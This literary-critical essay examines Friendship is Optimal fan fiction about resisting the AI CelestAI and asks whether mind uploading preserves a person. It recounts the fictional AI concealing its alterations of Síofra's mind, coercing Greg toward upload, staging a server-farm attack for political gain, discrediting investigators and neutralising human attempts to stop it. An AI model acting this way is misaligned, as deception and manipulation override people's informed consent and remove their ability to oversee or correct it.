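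She also gets an incomplete answer when she asks whether she is still herself. By then the narrator has told the reader that CelestAI threw away most of her brain's pattern, the part that all humans share, and replaced it with an improved standard version. CelestAI doesn't mention this, but asks for her name and whether she remembers her life, and lets her conclude that she has answered her own question. She may or may not be right, but she reaches that conclusion without being told something many people would want to know.

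Her contentment can't settle the question either. CelestAI says it dealt with any discomfort about her new body before it woke her, so it has already changed how she feels about at least one part of being a pony. Later she finds it odd that having her mind read constantly doesn't seem threatening. Perhaps she has good reason to feel safe, or perhaps she would have felt differently in Berlin. She tells herself that CelestAI can only do good things, then corrects this to "Or at least satisfying things," so she can still see the difference, though it doesn't trouble her.

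Readers of the early chapters expected different endings. One who knew Chatoyance's other work was sure that things would turn out all right for Síofra. Another looked at the cover picture and wondered what would make her regret her decision. A third was frightened but didn't know why. On her first day, at least, Síofra regrets only that she hesitated.

Chatoyance does not treat the hesitation as foolish. CelestAI tells Síofra that courage means doing something even though you are very afraid, and praises her for going ahead, not for having understood that she was safe. Chatoyance answers the blurb's question about trust more fully for her readers than for Síofra. The narrator assures readers that CelestAI will care for Síofra, if care means what CelestAI does rather than what it feels. Síofra had to decide before she could know this, and she learned what she did afterwards with a mind that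 CelestAI had already repaired.

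## The case for refusing, and for trying to stop the AI

Greg, the hero of Defoloce's *Always Say No*, has repeatedly refused the offer that Síofra accepts. When the story begins, about 55,000 humans are left on Earth, and CelestAI expects the number to fall to 50,000 by the end of the year as people emigrate or die. Seattle still has some inhabitants, but most other cities are empty. According to TV Tropes, Greg cannot find anyone unless CelestAI tells him where to look.

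The AI tells Greg this because he works for it. Some of the people left have decided to upload but can't reach an Equestria Experience centre, so he goes and gets them. He served in Afghanistan with the US Army, handling ammunition, and he is good at staying alive. The first man he rescues, Peter Combs, has nearly drunk himself to death, and Greg has to make him vomit.

Greg's later rescues are worse. Keith, a former investment banker, has decided that burning all the money he can find will revive the economy, and Greg wakes up tied to a pile of cash that Keith plans to burn. Keith's daughter partly frees Greg before she dies in the fire. Greg tries to save Keith, but he dies too, and Greg has to tell Jane, the surviving member of the family, what happened. In another chapter, Greg carries a dying girl, Lydia, while a pack of feral dogs hunts them.

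### Greg's reason for staying

In an argument about Equestria, Greg calls it a bubble and an amusement park where everything is a show. He explains, "Nothing I can do in there matters," and adds, "Out here, I can still matter."

Greg's objection is about what his actions change. A house in Equestria would burn only because CelestAI allowed it, and a filly he failed to pull out would wake up in hospital, whereas on Earth somebody dies if he is late. Greg could agree that the food in Equestria is wonderful and still refuse, so the pleasures of Síofra's first day don't answer his objection.

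Some of what Greg says is harder to defend. At times he tells CelestAI that it kills the people it uploads, yet he believes he saves their lives by bringing them to it. TV Tropes calls this doublethink. But his main argument doesn't depend on the claim about killing. Combs would be dead if Greg had not come, and Combs may find life in Equestria well worth living even if Greg would find his own work there pointless.

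A second difficulty is that CelestAI also arranges much of Greg's life outside. It chooses his missions, keeps his power and water on, and tells him where to find supplies, sometimes using the memories of people who have uploaded. Greg once asks whether an extra task would count as a side-quest in Equestria Online. On long drives, CelestAI entertains him with trivia questions of exactly the right difficulty. He is already playing something like a game, although the death of Keith's daughter is real. CelestAI rebuilds several dead characters as ponies in this story, using what it has learned about them and the memories of people who knew them, but TV Tropes says Defoloce leaves it unclear whether these ponies are more than a comfort to the living.

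CelestAI comes closest to answering Greg when it shows him his parents, who have already uploaded and happen to be talking about him. Greg finds the timing too convenient and decides that CelestAI faked the scene. CelestAI loses patience and tells him that his parents twice watched their only son leave for a war zone, and that they ask every day how much longer he will stay in such a world.

If that is true, Greg could do something in Equestria that matters and that he can't do anywhere else. His parents are worried about a real danger to a real person, and only his arrival would end it. He never disputes this. He doesn't believe the conversation took place, and he can't check, because CelestAI could imitate his parents perfectly.

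### The general and the Neo-Luddites

In Seattle, Greg finds General Hugo Pelwicz, who once fought CelestAI as his archenemy but has given up. While society was still functioning, CelestAI put an Equestria Experience centre inside one of his military bunkers and persuaded his men to upload in front of him. He was furious then, but he no longer cares.

General Pelwicz has kept his nerve. He can still disarm and kill much younger men, and he barely complains when a sniper shoots off his hand. But when his enemies capture him and prepare to beat military secrets out of him, he just tells them, because the secrets no longer matter to him. He thinks he was once like Greg. "I'm done," he says, and he warns Greg that saving people "won't keep you going forever." Greg's errands usually end at an upload centre, so Pelwicz has probably given up refusing to upload as well as fighting.

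The men who capture Greg are Neo-Luddites, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. They hate CelestAI and anybody who has served it, and Pelwicz suspects they have spies among Seattle's other survivor groups. They know Greg as the Man in White, the hero of a legend that CelestAI spreads to impress "blackouts", the story's term for people living in isolation. The Neo-Luddites plan to shoot both prisoners outdoors, where CelestAI's satellites will see it. Greg escapes by holding the small son of their leader, Blevins, in front of his head and chest, then lets the boy go unharmed.

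Defoloce's Neo-Luddites commit a good deal of violence but, as far as TV Tropes records, give very little reasoning for it. Iceman's premises would support a better argument. Refusing to upload isn't enough for someone who wants to live in an ordinary human town, because the town disappears when the neighbours leave. CelestAI needs nobody's permission to empty the world around those who stay. The people who agree to upload also don't know that CelestAI will take apart the Earth and every animal on it once the last human is gone. A resister could reasonably say that nobody has the right to consent to that on everyone else's behalf.

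Shooting a rescuer and a retired general does nothing for this cause, and neither do the bombs. Before the story begins, somebody set off a ten-kiloton nuclear weapon in Seattle. Some survivors think the Neo-Luddites wanted to make a dramatic statement, and others suspect the government staged the attack to blame them. Greg thinks the Neo-Luddites were making a last attempt to destroy CelestAI, mainly because the idea was "really dumb" and so were their earlier ones.

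Governments did no better at stopping CelestAI. Several launched nuclear missiles as society collapsed. CelestAI took control of the missiles, steered them away and kept them from exploding, though a few small warheads did go off around the world. It kept the explosions out of the news to prevent a panic, and Greg was shocked when Pelwicz told him about them.

### How CelestAI gets Greg to upload

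Early in the story, Greg asks CelestAI why it isn't trying to persuade him. It replies that it has tried before, and "You always say no." But it has not given up. It has noticed that he dislikes being handled gently, and promises to use fewer euphemisms. At one point it seems to change tactics and threatens him. Greg answers that he has done and suffered too many disgusting things for any threat to work on him.

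The missions push him toward uploading more steadily. CelestAI benefits from almost every one, because it either gains the person Greg was sent for or gives Greg another reason to upload. He gets hurt more and more often. One blackout, a former soldier, tosses him a loaded pistol from twenty-one feet away and charges at him with a knife to see which of them will survive. Greg is furious when he finds that CelestAI has used him as an assassin against a dangerous blackout.

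Greg's most awkward case is Red Pearl, an escaped convict who was jailed for attempted murder and has filled a college campus with traps. He knows her only by her pony name. She makes him dance, covers him in manure and has him thrown out of a window when he gets a question wrong. When he reaches her room he shoots her at once, wounding her fatally but leaving her time to get to a centre. CelestAI then plays the sympathetic friend and talks her into going. Red Pearl had been planning to murder Greg when he came closer, so he has a good excuse, but he and CelestAI have still made her choose between uploading and bleeding to death.

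Greg wins once. CelestAI refuses to upload a child unless he uploads with her, but he forces it to give in. He can do this because CelestAI wants both of them and risks losing the child if he calls its bluff. A refuser with nobody else to bargain over, such as the last man in Iceman's novella, doesn't have this advantage.

Greg then loses most of his bargaining power, because CelestAI has been building robot ponies to do his job. It hinted at this early on, but he did not understand. Once the robots are ready, CelestAI no longer needs him on Earth and sends him on a rescue meant to infect him with a deadly strain of influenza. He escapes only by luck. When it tells him that he is no longer useful and will get no more missions, he falls apart and tries to drink himself into oblivion.

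Greg seems to have an ally for his last mission when he hears from Luna, the pony Hanna became. This Luna is a modified version that CelestAI created to avoid the outright lie of playing her itself. According to TV Tropes, Luna and CelestAI may be working on Greg together, one kind and one harsh. Both warn him repeatedly that the mission will kill him, but he decides to go. CelestAI lets him get caught in an explosion. He loses an arm, part of a leg and the sight of one eye, and is still trying to save himself when a robot Fluttershy arrives with a final offer to upload him. Defoloce ends the tenth chapter there and doesn't reveal until the twelfth that Greg uploaded.

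This goes further than anything CelestAI does to Lars, though it probably still doesn't meet CelestAI's narrow definition of coercion. Greg's reasons for agreeing don't matter to CelestAI either, who tells him, "For my purposes, intent and consent need not be congruent."

It is less obvious why CelestAI would take the risk. If Greg had refused, he would have died, and CelestAI would have lost any further chance to satisfy his values. It presumably expected him to say yes. It may also have judged that he would not live long anyway if he kept accepting such missions.

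### Whether his upload proves him wrong

Greg agrees to upload while he is bleeding to death, so his agreement is poor evidence against his argument. He had always refused to stop working and move to Equestria. The robot offers him a choice between Equestria and death, and he had never told anyone that he would rather die. He could still believe that nothing he did in Equestria would matter and prefer it to being dead.

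Greg's choice just before the explosion is more revealing. He thought the last mission would kill him, and he went even though he could have uploaded safely instead. While he was still free to choose, as far as he ever was, he put mattering ahead of staying alive. After the explosion he could do nothing more for anybody outside, so his stated reason for staying there no longer applied.

CelestAI builds machines that can do Greg's job, so the half of his argument that says people need him is no longer true. It never shows that he was wrong about Equestria. Anyone who says he is staying because people need him tells CelestAI exactly what to change.

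However, Greg's reason for refusing was always going to run out. He said he could *still* matter, but each person he delivered left fewer people for him to matter to. With 55,000 people left and the number falling, he might have had years of work. But even if CelestAI had been patient and had never built a robot or allowed an explosion, he would eventually have been left alone with it, and he would have needed a different reason to keep refusing. Pelwicz foresaw this when he warned Greg.

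CelestAI overpowers Greg without answering him, partly by using a truth about his position that he had preferred not to think about. After he uploads, it admits how far it went to get him there and tells him that he has a martyr complex. That may be partly true, since he had gone to what he thought was certain death soon after learning that nobody needed him. But he could enjoy sacrificing himself and still be right about what the sacrifice achieved, because Lydia would not have walked past the dogs on her own.

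### The attack that CelestAI wanted

When Greg lists the stupid things the Neo-Luddites have done, he includes "the Topeka Incident", but he has no idea what really happened there. Defoloce took the event from Eakin's *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*, whose readers know more about it than Greg does.

Eakin tells the story from a lawyer's point of view. In a list of recommended web fiction, Irpan (2016) preferred it to Iceman's novella because it focuses more on how people deal with one another, though a reader needs to have read about two-thirds of the novella to appreciate it. A lawyer is a useful character for the setting's early years, when uploading still needs political support. CelestAI can persuade people one at a time, but passing laws requires many people to agree at once.

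At this stage CelestAI wants support for a law called the PON-E Act. In the fifth chapter, according to TV Tropes, it leaks the location of one of its older server farms to an anti-AI group, knowing that the group will destroy it. After the attack, people hear of an enormous death toll, presumably of uploaded minds they believe were running there, and their sympathy for the victims leads them to support the act.

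A second benefit of choosing an old site is that its machines are only two or three years ahead of what human engineers can design, so anyone who judges CelestAI by them will greatly underestimate how advanced it is. The attackers have made CelestAI look like a fairly harmless victim.

TV Tropes calls the death toll "supposedly" massive, which suggests that few or none of the victims died. CelestAI had chosen the target and had time to move them. It would also be strange for an AI whose only purpose is to satisfy people's values to sacrifice thousands of people for a vote. The plan fits its habit of letting opponents believe they are winning when they are doing what it wants. The location it leaked was also accurate.

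The trick depends on what the public believes about uploading. Anyone who thinks an uploaded person is already dead would see the attack as destroying some computers. The attackers may well have thought so, and Greg sometimes talks the same way. But if most people think their uploaded relatives are alive, the attack looks like mass murder. Opponents who wanted to win the argument would have had to settle that question with the public before attacking.

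CelestAI would hardly have sacrificed a server farm for the PON-E Act if the act had been certain to pass. So there was a time in Eakin's story when voters and politicians could still have got in its way, and its opponents made the mistake of spending part of that time helping it. An ordinary campaign against the act might have worried CelestAI more than the attack did, although it would no doubt have had a plan for that too.

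Greg's ignorance also weakens his theory about Seattle. He blames the Neo-Luddites for the bomb because it resembles their earlier blunders, including Topeka, but CelestAI arranged Topeka. Nothing suggests that it arranged Seattle as well, and killing humans who might have uploaded would work against its goal. Still, the pattern is weaker evidence than Greg thinks, because he can't be sure the Neo-Luddites' failures were their own.

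### Ryan Szilard finds out

Ryan Szilard, the hero of Skyros's *Veritas Vos Liberabit* (2015; Latin for "the truth will set you free"), starts much earlier than Greg, when stopping CelestAI might still be possible. In the blurb, Ryan worries that Hofvarpnir is working on an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any kind of thinking a human can. The blurb adds that the conflict will reveal things about Ryan that he might rather have ignored.

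Ryan is right about Hofvarpnir, and he is well qualified to judge it. Readers who discussed the story under its last chapter describe him as an AI researcher who has been depressed since the death of his wife, Amy, also an AI researcher. The early chapters have government agents and a good deal of secrecy. One reader had hoped for a daring break-in and was a little disappointed that Ryan used a fake interview instead.

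Readers say his investigation ends with CelestAI getting him fired, in a way that tempts him towards suicide. One thought this went further than it had to, because CelestAI could have appeared on his computer and argued its case as soon as he began to work out what was happening. Another thought that CelestAI had used human investigators to track down rival AIs, then ruined the investigators' reputations once it no longer needed them. That reader compared CelestAI to a secret police force that avoids creating martyrs, because few people would listen to a disgraced investigator but his death might make them curious.

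Then CelestAI offers to bring Amy back, and Ryan readily agrees. Some readers admired this. One pointed out that two rational AI researchers would have no reason to object to a mind rebuilt in a computer. Another thought the offer removed an obstacle by persuading Ryan to upload when he was grieving and alone. That reader believed CelestAI had known from the start that having Amy back would not satisfy him in the long run.

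In the final chapter, Ryan is a pegasus called Mistral, and Amy has become Crystal Seed, a unicorn who can hold about seventy things in mind at once, compared with seven for an ordinary human or pony. She spends nearly all her time with others who have minds like hers. Mistral could have expanded his own mind to follow her, but he has said goodbye. He has married Pear Blossom, a strong and quiet mare, and is about to leave with her and her brother on an airship to explore the lands beyond Equestria.

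Before they leave, Luna asks Mistral whether he understands his own nature. He says he "never really learned how to be an ape". He had been in too much of a hurry, and afraid of dying. He had learned a great deal about the world but almost nothing about himself or other people, and this had made both him and them unhappy. He is glad to know himself now. One reader thought the deeper truth Skyros had hidden in the story was that Ryan's marriage to Amy had been toxic and manipulative.

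These may be real discoveries. Ryan could have misremembered his marriage even while grieving for it, and he could hardly have found that out while Amy was dead and he blamed himself. But he had set out to learn what Hofvarpnir was building and whether it was dangerous, and by the last chapter he no longer mentions that question. His remaining doubts are about things like why everyone in Equestria knows the word "zeppelin" when Count Zeppelin never lived there. He calls them abstract philosophical worries and finds they bother him less and less.

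He does not much like looking back at his old life either. He once considered asking CelestAI to replace it with a pony's past, which is surprising for a man who began by trying to expose a secret, and decided only that this was probably unnecessary. Luna tells him that she knows his nature entirely, and he accepts that she can see everything he is about to say. He learned whatever he has learned about himself in a world run by the AI he was investigating, which had good reason to want him to explore contentedly instead of continuing his research.

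Skyros opens the chapter with a quotation from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought people can decide what to do only when they know what story they are in. Ryan believed he was in a story about a man investigating a company, but CelestAI had him in a different one.

The story's readers disagreed about how well its two halves fit together. One reader, probably pjabrony, who wrote *All the President's Horses* (another commenter calls this reader "pja"), liked the investigation but thought Skyros never made full use of it. This reader wrote that the story ended up as an emigrant's story like many others. *Always Say No* was also an emigrant's story, but the hero's early reluctance still mattered at the end. Skyros largely agreed that the conflicts were not unified enough and that things happened too fast.

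The criticism of the plot is fair, but the break in the middle is also roughly what being won over by CelestAI would feel like. Ryan gets a wife back, then a different wife, then an airship, and stopping the AI no longer seems urgent to him, even though he hasn't lost an argument about it.

### Silver Star's anger

Silver Star, a unicorn in Syke Jr's five Horizonverse stories, does most of his resisting after he has emigrated. He lives in a shard modelled largely on Britain, with its own internet. He resists CelestAI privately, by glaring at the sky, yelling, or thinking rude things that he knows it can hear. TV Tropes' *The Horizonverse* describes no organised opposition to CelestAI in any of the five stories.

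Among Silver Star's grievances is that CelestAI has given him a pony name in place of the one his father chose. His father died before the family emigrated, and Silver Star is appalled when CelestAI offers to bring him back as a copy that nobody could tell from the original. CelestAI concedes that Silver Star would at first find such a pony unsatisfactory, but thinks that accepting it would still satisfy his values.

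He also refuses to speak to Gingersnap, a pegasus whom CelestAI has created to suit him. She seems perfect, and he resents CelestAI for bringing her into his life. He avoids her for several weeks, until he makes friends with somebody online who turns out to be her.

Gingersnap narrates some of the stories herself, and she doesn't think much of Silver Star's rebellion. When he accuses her of wanting to change him, she calls him ungrateful and reminds him that his mother and brother might want his father back too. Greg's parents could have said something similar. In both stories, one person's refusal is hard on people who love him, and their unhappiness is real even when CelestAI uses it.

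Silver Star gives way gradually. When he feels close to a breakdown, he tells CelestAI to "mindjack" him, and it repairs several of his mental troubles. Neither he nor Gingersnap cares for sex, and he won't let CelestAI make him enjoy it, though CelestAI thinks he would be happier in the long run if he did. He explains to Gingersnap while drunk why his refusal won't last: "She's always gonna win. She knows I know it."

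The last story takes place 250 years after Silver Star emigrated. He and Gingersnap have a daughter, and they kiss. TV Tropes concludes from this that they almost certainly accepted the change. It is hard to say whether that counts as a defeat. Anyone might want different things by then, even without an AI hoping for it, but Silver Star also had no way to stop CelestAI from waiting until he did.

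### Who holds out

Most of these resisters end up in Equestria. Greg agrees to upload when he would otherwise bleed to death, and Ryan agrees while he is grieving. Silver Star is angry for a long time and then apparently less so. Pelwicz has stopped fighting by the time Greg meets him. Iceman's last man does hold out until he dies, but Silver Star may never die, so to hold out he would have to keep refusing forever.

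Nobody stops CelestAI in any of these stories, but some characters win smaller victories. Greg gets a child uploaded without going himself. He also escapes the influenza, though only by luck, and CelestAI had another plan ready. The Neo-Luddites are still shooting at people years after society collapsed. The group in Eakin's story destroys everything it set out to destroy, and is worse off for it.

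The rules of the setting make this pattern likely. The consent rule lets people refuse for themselves, and a very stubborn person may succeed. No rule lets anyone veto what CelestAI does with other people, or stops it from protecting itself and sabotaging its opponents. TV Tropes classes it as an "Invincible Villain" because it can get nearly anybody to help it expand, including those who think they know better. Saving everyone therefore means outwitting CelestAI, while a person who only wants to be left alone needs it to follow the consent rule.

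An opponent would have had a better chance of stopping CelestAI at the beginning. In the comments on *Veritas Vos Liberabit*, Skyros considered setting another story in the period when people had PonyPads but could not yet upload, because constraints make things more interesting. CelestAI would be weaker then, and an opponent would not have to worry about dead relatives who might come back.

Loki is the only AI that humans manage to stop in Iceman's novella. Hofvarpnir switched it off, which Hanna could do because Loki was still a program in her own studio, as CelestAI was for a while. TV Tropes faults Hanna for believing that she had to hurry, when she was rich enough to build whatever AI she thought the world needed rather than one limited to friendship and ponies. Within the setting's rules, a resister's best chance of winning would have been to talk to Hanna before the game came out.

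## Whether the person who is scanned survives

Greg chose Equestria over bleeding to death, and his choice made sense only if the pony who woke up there was Greg. Síofra took the same risk in Berlin, though she was healthy and could have waited. If the pony in the castle bed is somebody else, a stranger with Síofra's memories gets the keen sense of smell, the stallion and the foals.

Readers agree that the machine destroys Síofra's brain and that a mind with her memories, altered to move and feel as a pony does, wakes up in the castle as Lavender Rhapsody. They disagree about whether that mind is Síofra or whether she died in the chair.

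In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) separates two questions that somebody in her position would want answered. The first is whether the uploaded mind will be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that mind. The second is whether it will be her, since a happy, fully conscious pony could still be a new person.

### What CelestAI tells Síofra

At bedtime, Lavender asks whether she is still herself. She can give both her names, and she says she has been checking herself all day. CelestAI treats her memory of her old life as the answer.

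CelestAI's test is close to John Locke's seventeenth-century view that people are the same as whoever they can remember being. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, gave the standard objection in 1736. People can remember only their own experiences, so we have to know whose experiences they were before we can call them memories. CelestAI assumes the answer by saying "own" when she asks, "You remember your own life do you?" Lavender has detailed and accurate impressions of Síofra's life, but a good copy would have them too.

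Lavender decides that she isn't a copy, or a "P-Zombie or Chinese Room". A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Lavender can rule out being a zombie just by noticing that she is smelling flowers, but she has no similar way to find out whether she is a copy.

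Chatoyance's narrator seems to have no doubt that the person survives. The narrator calls the body in the machine an "empty", as if its occupant had moved out, and the brain's owner "the biological Lavender Rhapsody" before the pony has taken a breath. A writer who thought uploading was fatal could describe the same ten hours but call the body Síofra.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

Because Chatoyance describes the flowers from inside Lavender's mind, readers know that Lavender is conscious. A real emigrant would have no narrator to confirm this. Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a system with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He concedes that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious,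 but points out that the same is true of neurons.

In his main argument, Chalmers imagines a machine that replaces a woman's brain with computer parts a little at a time, each doing exactly what the old part did. She behaves normally and keeps saying that she is conscious. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade away or remain. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron could make the difference between a full mental life and none, which he thinks extremely unlikely. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white and still sincerely insist that colours looked the same as ever. He doubts that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that her consciousness would probably remain.

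Chalmers's argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do, and that each new part works just like the one it replaces. The second assumption fails for Síofra, because CelestAI replaces most of her mind's pattern with its improved standard version. The argument therefore doesn't cover her case, though a functionalist would probably still expect Lavender to be conscious.

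Chalmers also explains why consciousness doesn't settle who she is. A molecule-for-molecule twin of a person would have the same kind of experiences as that person. But if a murderer killed one of them, that one would be dead, even if the other lived.

### If the machine had left Síofra alive

The best-known test of these intuitions comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a teletransporter that records the state of every cell in his body and destroys it, while a machine on Mars builds an exact replica from new matter. He then imagines a newer model that leaves his body intact. He can talk to his replica on Mars, but the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. Parfit calls this the branch-line case, because the man on Earth is at the end of a short side branch while the main line continues on Mars.

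If the machine in Berlin scanned Síofra without hurting her, she could get up from the chair and go home. Lavender would still wake up in Canterlot and, at bedtime, ask CelestAI whether she was still herself. She would give both names, remember Berlin and decide that she wasn't a copy. Every word of the conversation could be the same as in Chatoyance's story, even with Síofra standing in her kitchen. Lavender would pass CelestAI's test in both cases, so passing it can't show that she is Síofra.

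According to the biological view of identity, a person survives only if her brain or body does. On that view, Síofra is the woman in the kitchen, and Lavender is a new person with Síofra's memories, so when the machine destroys the brain, as it usually does, Síofra dies.

On the psychological view, a person survives if their earlier memories, intentions and character cause the later ones in the right way. Lavender meets this condition, but so does the woman in the kitchen. They can't both be Síofra, because they would then be the same person, and one is eating ramen while the other is listening to a lullaby.

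Parfit answered that identity matters less than people think. He compared such cases to splitting a brain and putting each half into a new body. Both halves live on, and neither has a better claim to be the original. He thought the original person should care about psychological continuity, which he called relation R, and she can have that with two people at once. On his view, uploading would be about as good for Síofra as ordinary survival.

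On Parfit's view, if somebody told Síofra in the kitchen that the machine would come back for her that night, she ought not to mind very much, since Lavender already has everything except one day's memories. This is an uncomfortable conclusion, and Parfit admitted that he found his own view hard to keep believing.

A third group of philosophers thinks a person survives as whoever continues her most closely. While Síofra is in her kitchen, that is Síofra. If the machine destroys her brain during the scan, it is Lavender. This gives most people the answers they want, but it means that whether Lavender is Síofra or a copy depends on whether a machine in Berlin destroyed Síofra's brain, even though Lavender herself would be exactly the same in either case.

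Chalmers, who calls his two survivors BioDave and DigiDave, turns the example into an argument for the pessimists. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is standing there, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could change that. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is that Dave splits and survives as both men, but he notes that this raises awkward questions about their rights. BioDave would naturally expect to keep Dave's possessions and friends, but Síofra made her best friends in Equestria, and she could switch on her PonyPad that evening and find Thunder Steed kissing Lavender.

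CelestAI destroys the brain, so no emigrant meets a copy of herself. But even the usual procedure has a very short side branch, because Lavender can't remember the last few minutes before the upload. Nobody in Equestria has inherited the thoughts Síofra had as she sat in the chair, breathed deeply and agreed. Parfit discussed a similar case, in which a sleeping pill erases a person's memory of the half hour before falling asleep. People don't think the pill kills anyone, so the missing minutes alone can't show that Síofra died. But the cases differ, because the person who took the pill still has the same brain in the morning.

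### Replacing the brain slowly

Readers have also argued about whether the method matters. On TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page for second thoughts about the novella, one contributor bluntly states the pessimistic view that everyone who uploads is dead and the ponies are copies that don't know it. The contributor compares this to the dilemma in the video game *Soma* and suspects that CelestAI has altered the ponies to keep them from thinking too deeply about it.

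The reply on the same page is that in some writers' stories, each neuron moves into Equestria separately while the brain stays awake and active. The only reason emigrants can't remember this is that memories don't form during the procedure.

Chalmers gives reasons for thinking this would help. He imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain every month for a hundred months, and calls the result after *n* months Dave*n*. Dave1 is surely still Dave, Dave2 is the same person as Dave1, and so on. If each is the same person as the one before, Dave100, whose brain is entirely artificial, is Dave too. Anyone who denies this seems to have to say that Dave died in a particular month. Chalmers can then divide that month's replacement into smaller and smaller steps, until replacing a single neuron would have to kill Dave, even though people lose neurons all the time.

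The argument has the same form as an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet eventually there is no heap. An opponent can likewise say that Dave dies by degrees. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, and it isn't clear why that wouldn't kill people by degrees too. His case is strongest if Dave stays awake throughout, because then a single stream of consciousness runs from the first month to the last.

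Chalmers next speeds the process up. If Dave survives it over years, he should survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and it would be strange if he died only when the machine replaced everything at once. Pessimists can reverse the argument and say that if instant uploading is death, and speed makes no difference, slow uploading is death too. They can also say that the intermediate stages keep Dave alive, just as people tend to think a ship remains the same ship when carpenters replace its planks one by one, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers is reasonably confident about gradual uploading, but would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind.

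Síofra's upload falls somewhere between the two. The metal copy of her brain grows over ten hours, which sounds gradual, but Chatoyance doesn't show it taking over Síofra's thinking while she is awake. CelestAI edits the recorded pattern before running it, and Lavender wakes "as from a dream". There seems to be a gap during which nobody is thinking Síofra's thoughts, so Chalmers's strongest case doesn't cover her.

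A TV Tropes contributor answers that sleep interrupts consciousness too, and asks whether people die every time they lose it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a person is an unbroken stream of consciousness. It doesn't count against the biological view, because a sleeper's brain stays intact and keeps working, while Síofra's brain is powder by the time Lavender wakes up.

Some readers find the argument tiresome. In the Eldraeverse post about the novella's horrors, the writer sets aside the "wibbling" of commenters who believe in "continuity identity", presumably the view that a person survives only if something, such as her brain or consciousness, continues without a break. The writer thinks the novella's humans got absurdly lucky, because most go on existing as "minds recognizably descended from their previous iterations".

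The commenters could agree with that and still think everyone had died, since a daughter is recognisably descended from her mother but is a different person. Lavender would be just as recognisably descended from Síofra if Síofra were still alive in her kitchen, and Síofra would not want a machine to shatter her. Parfit can at least give a reason why she ought to be less upset, but impatience without an argument like his doesn't answer her objection.

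### Waking up with a pony's instincts

Emigrants to Equestria differ from the people who were scanned as soon as they wake up, unlike Parfit's replica, which matches the original cell by cell, and Chalmers's DigiDave, which works exactly as Dave did. Lavender twitches her ear towards a voice, and lays her neck across Thunder Steed's back without having learned that ponies embrace this way. His scent makes her heart beat faster before she knows why. In *Always Say No*, according to TV Tropes, Greg can move his pony body immediately but flies badly until he relies on his new instincts. CelestAI must have given him these instincts, because nothing in his human life could have taught him to fly.

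On the biological view, these alterations don't matter, because the emigrant has already died. They matter more on the psychological view, because each one removes some of the connection between the two minds. Síofra's alterations look survivable. Puberty also changes people's bodies and how other people's bodies affect them, and we still regard the adult as the same person as the child. Lavender still has nearly all her memories and her habit of worrying.

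It is harder to judge what she lost when CelestAI replaced part of her mind. If Síofra consists of what made her different from other people, she lost little, because all humans share that part. But the way she felt fear or hunger was also part of her life, even if other people felt them in much the same way. CelestAI decided what counted as an improvement, and the chapter doesn't show it asking her.

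The timing of the changes is another difficulty. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul of her mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. CelestAI makes all of Síofra's initial changes before it wakes her. Lars's later change in the novella is closer to what Chalmers describes, because he had lived as a pony for a month before he asked for it. CelestAI could have treated everybody this way, though people would have kept falling over for some weeks.

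Alterations like Síofra's therefore make it somewhat harder to claim that the person survived, and larger ones could make it much harder. Mistral, in Skyros's *Veritas Vos Liberabit*, thought about having CelestAI replace his human past with a pony's. If he had, he would have answered CelestAI's questions with a pony's name and childhood, and failed the test that Lavender passed. The emigrants who chose to be born again as foals may have changed even more. CelestAI doesn't tell Lavender how much they remember. If they remember nothing, then arguably someone else is having the better childhood that those unhappy adults wanted for themselves.

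### Greg's passengers and Silver Star's father

Greg describes uploading as killing, but he also believes he saves the people he delivers and doesn't want to believe that his friends and family are dead. TV Tropes calls this doublethink, which would be fair if he were certain that uploading is fatal.

It would be less fair if Greg were merely unsure whether people survive uploading. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025), a thesis arguing that they can, begins with a patient who has only hours to live after a car crash. The doctors offer either to upload the patient's mind to a supercomputer, which would control a new body, or to attempt a dangerous brain transplant. Without the transplant option, the decision would be easy, since even a small chance of surviving is better than none. Lydia, the dying girl whom Greg carries past the dogs, is roughly in that position. Greg could consistently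 deliver people like her and refuse to go himself while he was healthy. By the time the robot Fluttershy finds him, he is in the same position as Lydia.

Red Pearl's case is different because she was healthy until Greg shot her. He forced her to move if uploading preserves people, but he murdered her if it kills them, and her pony's survival would be no defence. Greg can't know which he did, and he had less excuse for risking her life than for risking his own.

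In Syke Jr's Horizonverse, Silver Star is horrified when he is offered a copy of his dead father, which raises the same problem. Chalmers calls this kind of revival reconstructive uploading. He imagines a superintelligent AI rebuilding Einstein from writings, recordings and other people's testimony. An optimist would compare the result to Einstein waking from a long coma, and a pessimist would call it a copy. Someone who believes that people survive as their closest continuer might have to agree with the optimist, because Einstein's body is no longer available as a closer continuer.

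Silver Star reacts like a pessimist, but he is an upload himself. On the biological view, the boy whose father died is dead too, and the pony refusing the copy of his father is also a copy. Silver Star could answer that CelestAI made him directly from a living brain, while it would have to reconstruct his father from records and other people's memories. That difference matters, particularly if the records are poor, but it concerns how much of a person is preserved. He would still need a reason to think that anyone survives uploading at all.

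### How philosophers answer

Philosophers are more doubtful about uploading than most emigrants are. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers whether a person survives having her brain replaced with a digital emulation. Of the roughly one thousand who answered, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards the view that she survives, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that she dies, and 18.4% gave some other answer.

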